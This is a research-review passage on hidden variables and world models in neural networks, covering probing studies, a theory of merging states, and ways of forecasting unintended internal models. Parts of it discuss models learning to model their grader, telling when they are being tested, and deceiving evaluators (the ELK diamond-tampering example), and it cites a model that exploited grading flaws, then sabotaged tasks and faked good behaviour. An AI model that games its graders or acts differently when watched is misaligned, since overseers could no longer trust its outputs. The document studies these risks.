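The table compares the nine cases, two of which have two rows each because their results differ. The last five columns are the five tests. A dash means no study described above ran the test. "Weak" means researchers compared the probe only with an untrained network, random directions or the raw input.

| Case | Hidden variable | Training objective | Decoded | Above floor | Used | Coherent | Transfers |
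|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random processes | Belief about the current state | Next token | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | – |
| Othello, random games | Owner of each square | Next token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in openings | Mixed |
| Taxi, random walks | Current corner | Next token | Yes | Weak | Yes | Partly | – |
| Taxi, shortest routes | Current corner | Next token | Yes | Weak | Little | No | – |
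| Orbits | Force on the planet | Next position | Partly | Weak | – | – | No |
| Video (V-JEPA 2) | Object out of sight | Masked features | In the encoder, hardly in the prediction | No | – | – | – |
| Boxes | Contents of every box | Next token | Only the queried box | Yes, for that box | Yes, for that box | Partly | – |
| Shuffled objects | Current order | Mostly direct labels | Not needed | Depends on the design | Yes | Up to some length | – |
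| Chess games | Players' strength | Next character | Yes | Weak | Yes | – | – |
| Chatbot users | Age, gender and so on | Next token, then post-training | Yes, in role-play | No | Yes, when pushed | – | – |
| Test or real use | Purpose of the prompt | Next token, often with post-training | Partly | Weak | Partly | – | – |

No network passes all five tests. Probes found at least part of the variable in almost every case, so the cases differ more in whether the network uses what a probe can decode. A probe reads the taxi's corner with over 90% accuracy from both kinds of taxi network, but only the random-walk network relies on it much. How well a variable can be decoded may also not match how it is used within a single model. Xie and Alanwar trained a probe on V-JEPA 2's predictions for an opened box, and it detected almost perfectly whether a ball had gone in, although the predictions contained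 nothing like a ball in the right place. In OLMo 3, the direction that separates tests from ordinary prompts hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, but Heidari and colleagues found that pushing along it had a larger effect at each later stage.

### Five factors

One way to compare the cases is by how much a variable improves prediction. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example with a version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns. Every column is a legal move until it fills up, so on a tall board, a model that always gave each column a probability of one in seven would seldom predict an illegal move, though it would not track the board at all. It would also score zero for recall on their distinction test.

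Othello allows a finer comparison, because at any point in a game only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that linear probes were more accurate on those squares than on the others, and that the gap was larger in deeper layers. But the network also represented the other squares, which seems unnecessary for a model trained only to predict the next move.

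Rofin and colleagues explain this by splitting the training signal that shapes a network's activations at one position into three parts:

- The direct part comes from the loss on the very next token.
- The pre-cached part comes from later losses, because attention at later positions can look back at this one.
- The shared part exists because the same weights run at every position, so a skill that helps at one position also operates where it doesn't help.

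They then repeated a training run with the same data in the same order, and measured how far each part moved the network towards its final record of each square. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the direct part had no detectable effect (a 95% interval of −4.7 to 2.7 on their scale), but the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) and the shared part (2.9 to 9.9) both helped. So a network can learn a variable that doesn't help predict the next move if the variable is useful later or elsewhere. In small networks trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached part raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech did about as well as before. Grammar apparently needs little preparation, while other aspects of a story need more.

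A variable also has to leave traces in the input, but if the traces are too plain, nobody can show that the network computed the variable. This is the problem with role-played chatbot users, whom word counts identify as well as probes do. Real users' conversations may contain almost no evidence of the users' traits. In Othello, the moves completely determine the board, but working out the colours of the discs from them takes a lot of computation. This is one reason the Othello evidence is much clearer than the evidence about users.

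How hard a variable is to compute depends on the architecture. All seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on Othello learned to make legal moves, but recurrent networks that allow negative factors learn to track swaps of unnamed objects far more easily than transformers of similar size. A transformer can also look up earlier tokens instead of keeping a summary, as the models that Tang and colleagues studied seem to do with the boxes.

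Varied data matter because a network can learn a distinction only if it appears in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity point out that chess games between strong players contain neither illegal moves nor bad ones, so next-token training on them gives a network no signal for telling the two apart. They therefore also trained networks with objectives that target the rules or the board more directly. But random data are not always better, as their results against a random opponent showed.

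The last factor is the training objective, including details that developers chose for other reasons. V-JEPA's masks hide the same patches for the whole clip. Xie and Alanwar trace this choice to an earlier finding by its developers that masks limited in time made the task too easy. One such mask lowered the score on a benchmark for recognising everyday actions with objects by 3.8 points. Whole-clip masks give a model less training on things that are visible and then disappear. It is uncertain whether this is why V-JEPA 2 loses track of a hidden ball, since further training with the same kind of mask partly fixed the problem.

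### What it costs to merge two states

Several of these factors come down to how often, and how strongly, a hidden fact changes what comes next. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, turns this into an exact quantity. In this theory, an *encoding* sorts world states into groups, and the model treats all the states in a group alike. The best it can then do is predict the average of their next-token probabilities. Dalla Riva proves that its loss will be

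$$L^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\,\mathrm{JS}_x(c)\Big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token $Y$ that remains given the text so far, $C$, and the world state, $W$. The second is the extra loss from merging states. $\pi_x$ is the share of the time that group $x$ applies, and $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much the next-token probabilities of the states in that group differ in context $c$. It is zero only when those probabilities are identical. Merging two states therefore adds no loss if their next-token probabilities are the same in every training context, and adds some otherwise. Dalla Riva calls an encoding *ecologically veridical* if it merges states only when doing so adds no loss.

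Take two equally likely states and a point in the text where the next token must be "yes" or "no". In one state "yes" has a probability of 0.9, and in the other 0.5. A model that merges them predicts 0.7 for both. Writing $H(q)$ for the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $q$, the cost is

$$H(0.7) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(0.9) + H(0.5)\big] \approx 0.881 - 0.734 = 0.147 \text{ bits}.$$

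If the difference matters at only one token in a thousand, the average extra loss falls to about 0.00015 bits per token. A 1.3-billion-parameter language model in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* has a perplexity of 10.5, which is a loss of about 3.4 bits per token, or about 23,000 times as much.

A perfect optimiser would still take the gain. To model a preference for simple solutions, Dalla Riva adds a penalty of $\beta$ for each bit of information that the encoding keeps about the world state. Keeping two groups of states apart then pays only if

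$$\mathbb{E}_c[\mathrm{JS}] > \beta\,h(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the time that one of the two applies and $h(\lambda)$ is the information needed to say which. For equally likely states, $h$ is one bit. The distinction in the example therefore survives any $\beta$ below 0.147 if it matters at every token, but only a $\beta$ below 0.00015 if it matters at one in a thousand. Rare states disappear sooner. If the state with the 0.9 probability came up only 1% of the time, the gain at every token would be 0.0053 bits and the information 0.081 bits, so a $\beta$ of 0.065 would be enough to remove the distinction.

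The strength of this pressure in a real network is unknown. Dalla Riva explicitly assumes $\beta$ and does not derive it from ordinary training. Even a gain of 0.00015 bits per token adds up to about 15 million bits over the 100 billion tokens on which the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained, and that could well justify using some of a network's capacity.

Dalla Riva checked the formulas on translations of three books, where the hidden world state is the language. The theory predicts which languages the best encoding will merge next as $\beta$ rises. Its predictions were correct at every step for Dante's *Commedia* and at all but one step for the *Communist Manifesto*. These were exact calculations, so they test the mathematics more than they test neural networks.

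A second experiment did train networks, small transformers that learned to predict Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. Dalla Riva varied how much of the training code kept its brackets, then tested whether the networks had a lower loss on real code than on the same code with its brackets shuffled. Networks that had never seen brackets showed no preference (a gap of −0.002). The gap was 0.46 when 10% of the code had brackets and 0.78 when all of it did. So learning to predict code with brackets was enough to produce the preference, without any labels. But a network could pass this test by learning which words usually stand next to a bracket, so the result doesn't show that the networks tracked how deeply the brackets were nested.

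### Which results fit

The account explains the shortest-route taxi network well, because that network can predict routes without distinguishing a map that includes a street no shortest route uses from a map that omits it. It also fits the network trained on both Othello and DelFlank, whose record of the DelFlank board faded on sequences that were too rare in training for tracking both boards to lower the loss much. And it fits Vakalis's hidden coefficient, which barely affected the loss and no probe could find.

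Distinctions that affect only later predictions cause no difficulty, because the loss averages over every context in training. This agrees with Shai and colleagues' finding that, in RRXOR, the activations separated beliefs that gave the same odds for the next bit. Rofin and colleagues' pre-cached and shared signals suggest how training can reward a model for making such distinctions in practice.

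The theory explains less about orbits because it determines which states a model must distinguish, but not how the model arranges them. Kepler's description and Newton's distinguish exactly the same states, so both have zero excess loss, and the formula does not favour the one from which a probe could easily read a force. Vafa and colleagues' test rewards an arrangement that their training objective does not require.

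### Where the account falls short

The assumption of ideal fitting fails most visibly. In Zhang and Li's experiment, small transformers received the correct arrangement of five objects as a label after every shuffle, and still learned little beyond its parity. Guessing among the 60 arrangements with the right parity adds $\log_2 60$, or about 5.9 bits, to the loss at every step. That is 40 times the extra loss in the worked example, yet the networks didn't learn to tell those arrangements apart. The theory quantifies the benefit of a distinction but has no term for how hard it is to compute or to find by training. Dalla Riva defines a "decoding gap", the extra loss of a model that can't make ideal use of its own encoding, but leaves its size for real transformers as an open problem.

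The encoding is also fixed, and the theory defines it by behaviour. Two states belong to the same group if a model with frozen weights makes the same predictions for both in essentially every context. By this definition, a lookup table could be ecologically veridical. A low excess loss therefore doesn't imply that any layer contains a readable record of the state, and it doesn't show when the model computes the state.

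This matters most for states that a model can recompute. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives a related result for predictors that keep only a summary of their history. Their unavoidable extra loss is the information that the full history adds about the next observation once the summary is known. A recurrent network has only its summary, so forgetting anything that would help predict the next observation adds to its loss. A transformer has every token in its context window, so it can avoid this loss without keeping a summary, provided it can work out the answer from those tokens in time. It then loses only the information that has left the window, as V-JEPA does with clips longer than a few seconds.

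Othello-GPT could in principle also put off computing the board, yet it represents the board at every move. This is probably because it has to predict a legal move at every position, and needs the board each time to do so. In the box prompts, only the final question depends on what is in a box. How often the data require a variable may therefore determine whether a transformer keeps it ready or looks it up. One could test this by training one copy of a network on box stories that ask about a random box after every sentence, and another on stories that ask only at the end.

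### Comparing the objectives

The table cannot show which objective is best. Almost all the text and game results come from next-token prediction, and the masked-prediction results come from video, so any difference between them could be due to the data rather than the objective. No study varies only the objective across all the cases.

Xie and Alanwar come closest to a direct comparison of training objectives for video. They ran similar tests on V-JEPA 2, which predicts masked features; VideoMAE, which predicts masked pixels; and Cosmos, which predicts the next token of compressed video. Of the models covered here, Cosmos is the closest to next-frame prediction. VideoMAE retained the least information about a hidden object, but the three models differ in much more than their objectives.

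The scoring rules also make the tests unequal. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a ball being behind a screen. A next-token predictor can output that probability directly. V-JEPA 2 must output a single value for each feature, and its training penalises the absolute error, so its best output is the median, which here is "no ball". A masked-feature model could therefore have a reasonable estimate and still appear to have lost track of the ball. This can't be the whole explanation, because V-JEPA 2's predictions often fell between the two outcomes.

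Comparisons on text and taxi routes are cleaner because researchers kept the data the same. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trained networks on the same random walks with four objectives. Next-latent prediction scored slightly higher than the others on compression, but predicting several tokens jointly scored only 0.32, about half the score of ordinary next-token training, so predicting further ahead doesn't reliably produce a more coherent map. On children's stories, linear probes were best at predicting words up to 20 tokens ahead when they used activations from next-latent prediction, which didn't reduce accuracy on the next token. The methods that predict several tokens were less accurate at predicting the next token.

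*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* explains why neither next-token nor next-latent prediction is sufficient alone. With only next-latent prediction, a network could predict its next vector perfectly by always producing the same one, which would contain no information about the text. A perfect next-token predictor's final vector can vary in any direction that doesn't affect the next token's probabilities, so running that vector forward without new text may produce errors.

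Changing the data has so far made more difference than changing the objective. Zhong and colleagues tried new objectives on shortest routes, but these improved compression far less than training on random walks with ordinary next-token prediction did, though the random-walk networks also had far more data.

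## Forecasting which unintended internal models will form

Karvonen's chess networks were trained only to predict the next character, but they learned to estimate how strong the players were. An *unintended internal model* is a world model like this, which no one trained the network to form. In a large language model, it might be an estimate of the author, the reader, the grader who scores the output, or the model's own situation. Forecasts are useful because researchers can only probe for variables they have thought of.

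### Questions to ask before looking inside

The five factors that distinguish the nine cases can be turned into questions about the training data and the design of the model:

1. How much would the loss rise if the model treated two situations alike, and at what share of tokens would it rise?
2. Does the earlier text give any evidence of which situation applies, and would word counts be enough to tell?
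3. Can the architecture work out the variable, and does it need the variable often enough to keep it ready?
4. Do the training data include cases where this variable changes but the things that usually go with it stay the same?
5. Does training score the model at the points where the variable matters?

The fourth question is easy to overlook. If every expert in the data wrote formally and every novice wrote casually, a network could track formality instead of expertise and predict just as well.

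A base model should learn to distinguish expert authors from novices. Expertise affects word choice and accuracy throughout a document, so each sentence adds evidence, and the web contains experts and novices on most topics. This forecast would be wrong if a probe for expertise did no better than word counts on texts matched for topic and style. It would also be wrong if pushing the activations towards "expert" made the continuations sound more technical but no more accurate, because the model would then be tracking style.

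A model trained with reinforcement learning may also form an internal model of its grader, the program or other model that scores each answer, but this is less certain. It would then distinguish correct answers from answers that the grader accepts. Suppose the grader runs tests on code, and the tests miss a serious bug in 5% of tasks. Tracking what the tests check can gain the model extra reward on at most those 5%. If the grader's mistakes were random, there would be no pattern to track. The model should therefore learn the distinction when mistakes are common and systematic, and hardly at all when they are rare or random. To test this forecast, one could train two copies of a model, one with the flawed grader and one with a corrected grader. The forecast would be wrong if both copies distinguished the two kinds of answer equally well.

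The third candidate is a base model's internal representation that someone is testing it. Recognising an exam paper improves prediction, but recognising that the questioner is testing an AI improves it only in the small part of the data that concerns AI. The data also contain few cases where such a tester and a student ask the same question. A base model should therefore distinguish exam-like text from other text, but have no common signal for tests that take the form of exam questions, harmful requests and casual messages. This forecast would be less likely to hold if a direction in the model's activations, found using one of these kinds of prompt, also separated tests from non-tests with matched wording in the other two. It would also weaken if newer training data included many transcripts of AI evaluations.

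### Predicting what a network learns from its data

These forecasts are only qualitative. The best-known attempt at a quantitative theory is by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called *quanta*, in order of how often each one helps with a prediction. If the $k$-th most useful quantum helps on a share $p_k$ of the data, and these shares follow a power law, then the loss $L_n$ after learning $n$ quanta also falls as a power law:

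$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

This would explain why the average loss falls smoothly as networks grow, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen using an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks, where networks learned each task abruptly and roughly in order of frequency.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" suggests that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. In the Pythia language models, the loss fell with size as a power law with exponent $\alpha \approx 0.083$. If every ability needs the same number of parameters, this exponent implies that an ability that helps a tenth as often would need a network about 8.4 times as large. To check the exponent, the researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by how the model's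 parameters would have to change to predict each one better. They ranked the groups by size and found that the sizes fell with a slope of −1.24 on a log-log plot, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. They put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, and changing the measured slope by 0.2 in either direction gives a factor between about 5 and 9.

The theory also treats quanta as independent and equally hard to learn. Predictions of most tokens in real text improved at several model sizes instead of one, so a typical prediction would have to depend on many quanta. Frequency alone also can't explain why the small transformers Zhang and Li trained on shuffled objects failed to learn something that would have helped at every step. Later accounts surveyed in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) therefore include other influences on the order of learning,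 such as which skills a network needs before it can learn another.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested the order in which models learn 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, translating it, or translating it and then reversing the letters. They recorded when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. It was 0.87 for two models of the same size, one trained with an emphasis on code and the other with an emphasis on ordinary language. In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned a combined task no earlier than its parts.

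The agreement is partly due to how they measured it. Tasks that a model never learned shared last place, so tasks too hard for every model raised the correlation. The agreement fell substantially when they instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

They also used tasks with similar activations to predict how accuracy on an unseen combined task would rise during training, with an $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. This is not yet a forecast of a future model, because the method takes those activations from prompts that the model already answers correctly. When they predicted from the simple tasks alone, the average error rose from about 0.11 to 0.24, where perfect accuracy is 1. Knowing when a model learns the simple tasks therefore leaves much unexplained about when it learns the combined one.

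The most exact prediction concerns only the loss, and two networks with the same loss could represent quite different things. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. They used these measurements, with no fitted parameters, to predict how fast the loss falls with more data. The predictions closely matched the results for GPT-2-style and Llama-style models trained on two datasets.

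### Predicting the shape of a representation

Word statistics can also predict how a network arranges related concepts. Karkada and colleagues, whose theory explains why probes can read coordinates from place names, applied the same idea to months. They assumed that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, and falls off exponentially. If $x$ is the time of year, scaled to run from −1 to 1, the word vectors should then consist of pairs of coordinates

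$$a_n\cos(\pi n x),\quad a_n\sin(\pi n x), \qquad a_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$, the one fitted number, sets how quickly the co-occurrence falls. The first pair ($n=1$) places the months on a circle. Each later pair goes round more times in a year and has a smaller radius, so the circle dominates. Karkada and colleagues found this shape in simple word vectors and in the activations of a large language model.

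The circle survived even the deletion of all statistics on how often one month occurs with another. So many other words are seasonal that the months' own co-occurrences are hardly needed. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August". This is useful for forecasting because an author's age, expertise or mood also shifts the frequency of many words at once. A hidden variable of that kind should be much easier to learn than one that affects a single rare phrase.

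*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extended the theory to categories. Nava and Wyart used WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones in a tree, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". Words closer together in the tree occur together more often. They proved from this that the directions along which the word vectors vary most should first separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. The vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens followed this pattern much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. The theory also reproduced a near-right-angle arrangement between general and specific concepts, which other researchers had explained by its usefulness to the model, so a tidy arrangement is not evidence that the model has a special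 mechanism for categories.

Both theories start with concepts the researchers chose and predict how the network will arrange them, but not which facts it will infer about a particular document. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that such theories describe a fixed geometry, whereas each layer of a language model transforms it. In one of Karkada and colleagues' examples, the months formed a clearer circle in later layers when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. Their theory doesn't cover this kind of processing, which a model needs to estimate who wrote a text.

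### Facts spread over many training documents

The evidence for a hidden variable has so far been in the prompt, but it can also be spread across the training data, with too little in any one document to identify the variable. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities labelled only with names like "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance identified the hidden city. Without the distances in the prompt, the fine-tuned models named the correct city 56% of the time. When they had to choose a typical food over foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one a probability of 57%.

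In other experiments, models that had seen only pairs of inputs and outputs could often write out the definition of a simple function, such as $x + 14$. Models trained on flips of a biased coin gave only rough answers about the bias. Still, Treutlein and colleagues could usually tell whether a model's coin had a bias of 0.7 or 0.8 from the probability that the model gave to a bias of 0.8. This worked for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Distinguishing these two biases with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples.

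In these tasks, each hidden fact had a label, such as "City 50337", to which a model could attach what it learned. One further task had no such label. Its outputs came from two functions chosen from a set of five, and the models had to identify the pair. They did better than chance, but poorly. All the experiments used chat models and purpose-built datasets with little irrelevant text, and Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could infer hidden facts complex enough to matter for safety in this way. The experiments also tested only the models' answers, so these results don't show what the activations contained.

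*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites findings that bear more directly on unintended models: fine-tuned models can describe the behaviour they have been trained to show, and models learn more from sources that other training data have shown to be reliable. A grader's habits, like the location of City 50337, are constant across training even if no single prompt reveals them. A model could therefore learn them in the same way, and searching the prompts for evidence of the grader would not detect this.

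### Distinctions are easier to forecast than concepts

Forecasting is hard mainly because a network may not learn the variable people have in mind. Othello-GPT, for example, encodes pieces as "mine" and "yours", while the first researchers looked for black and white. The loss depends on which situations a network distinguishes, and hardly at all on how it encodes the distinction.

A forecast is therefore safer if it specifies two sets of inputs that the activations will separate, and what must stay the same between them, than if it specifies a concept the model will represent. For example, a researcher can check whether the activations separate a question asked by a tester from the same question asked by a student, without deciding whether to call that difference a representation of being tested.

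### Reading out what a model has inferred

This obstacle is central to proposals to read a model's knowledge from its activations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. A network predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan might put a fake picture in front of the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To predict that video correctly, the network would have to account for the tampering. The task is to train a *reporter*, a second component that reads the network's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

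People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* converts the network's own record into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give different answers only when the video fools people, which is when people most need a correct answer.

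Penalising complicated reporters may not favour the direct translator, even though it doesn't have to imitate human reasoning. If the network described the room atom by atom, translating that into "the diamond is there" could be more complicated than simulating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator would output "yes" whenever the diamond appears on camera. A bad reporter could still earn the reward by using the network's activations as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

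For Othello, relabeling the discs was enough to solve the translation problem. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, where no such short translation exists.

Training on text may make the human simulator more likely. If a writer wrongly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, the best prediction of what they write next depends on that belief more than on the fact. Language models should learn, by the five questions, to estimate what authors believe, which is most of what a human simulator needs.

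Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among equally capable models may produce one that predicts the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting its own best estimate. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and a model can learn their pattern, then every model that performs optimally in all conditions will predict the evaluator's judgement. This agrees with the forecast about graders, but real training doesn't produce models that perform optimally in all conditions. The impossibility result covers only training that judges models by their behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that use activations. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe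 the world with the same variables, which removes the translation problem.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes for true statements generalise reasonably well from limited labelled data, which is encouraging for ordinary facts. But unless the test questions include some that people usually get wrong, a high score can't show whether the probe detects what is true or what people would say is true.

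### Whether large models converge

If all capable models ended up with the same representations, a variable found in one would probably appear in the next. The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, proposed in 2024, holds that models are converging in this way. Its main evidence, as described in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), is that models with different designs, data and objectives represent inputs more similarly as they get better at their tasks. One explanation is that they are all approaching an accurate statistical model of the same world.

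Sceptics say that some of this similarity comes from how it is measured. Larger models can score higher by chance, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) compared the scores with those for shuffled inputs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), overall similarity largely stopped growing with model size after this adjustment. Larger models were still more similar in which inputs they represented as nearest neighbours, but not in the distances between those inputs.

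*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of overall similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The architecture alone therefore produces a lot of similarity, which is a good reason to distrust raw scores. Training may still teach models something in common, because untrained networks could be alike in ways unrelated to meaning.

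*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the two sides disagree partly because they test different kinds of similarity. Another team had found that models' agreement about which inputs are neighbours falls sharply when the test set gets larger. The paper attributes this at least partly to counting a fixed number of neighbours. In a larger set, an input's nearest few neighbours are much closer to it, so the models have to agree on finer differences.

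*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even full agreement between models wouldn't settle what their representations are about. The remaining agreement about neighbours suggests that a distinction found in one large model may well exist in another, but a probe's direction probably won't work in the second model without refitting. Good performance doesn't guarantee that models share even the distinction, as the differences between the taxi networks showed.

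### What post-training can strengthen

A forecast based on pretraining data can go out of date as soon as post-training starts, because the new data change how often a distinction matters. If a distinction matters at one token in a thousand in pretraining but at one in ten in post-training, the average gain per token from making it becomes 100 times larger. The network only has to make more use of a distinction it has already learned.

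*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes post-training similarly. A pretrained model can imitate many kinds of character, and post-training selects a helpful, harmless assistant as the default. The difference between that assistant and, say, a flatterer affects only a small part of the pretraining text, but it can affect every reply in post-training. The effects can also spread well beyond the training examples. The paper cites a model that learned to exploit flaws in its grading and then also began to sabotage tasks and fake good behaviour.

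Developers may be able to forecast some of this spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models to show a trait, such as flattery, in one kind of task, then measured how often it appeared in that task and in others. On a scale that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, the two rates fell roughly on a straight line across several model families. A developer could use how strongly a trait appears in the training task, together with such a line, to estimate how far it will spread. The line predicts behaviour but doesn't show which internal distinction carries the trait.

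In OLMo 3, the separation between test prompts and ordinary ones grew during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because some example answers mentioned a possible test. Training one copy with those remarks and another without them would show whether they caused the growth. If the separation grew equally in both copies, something else in the fine-tuning data must have caused it, such as the exam-like format of many prompts.
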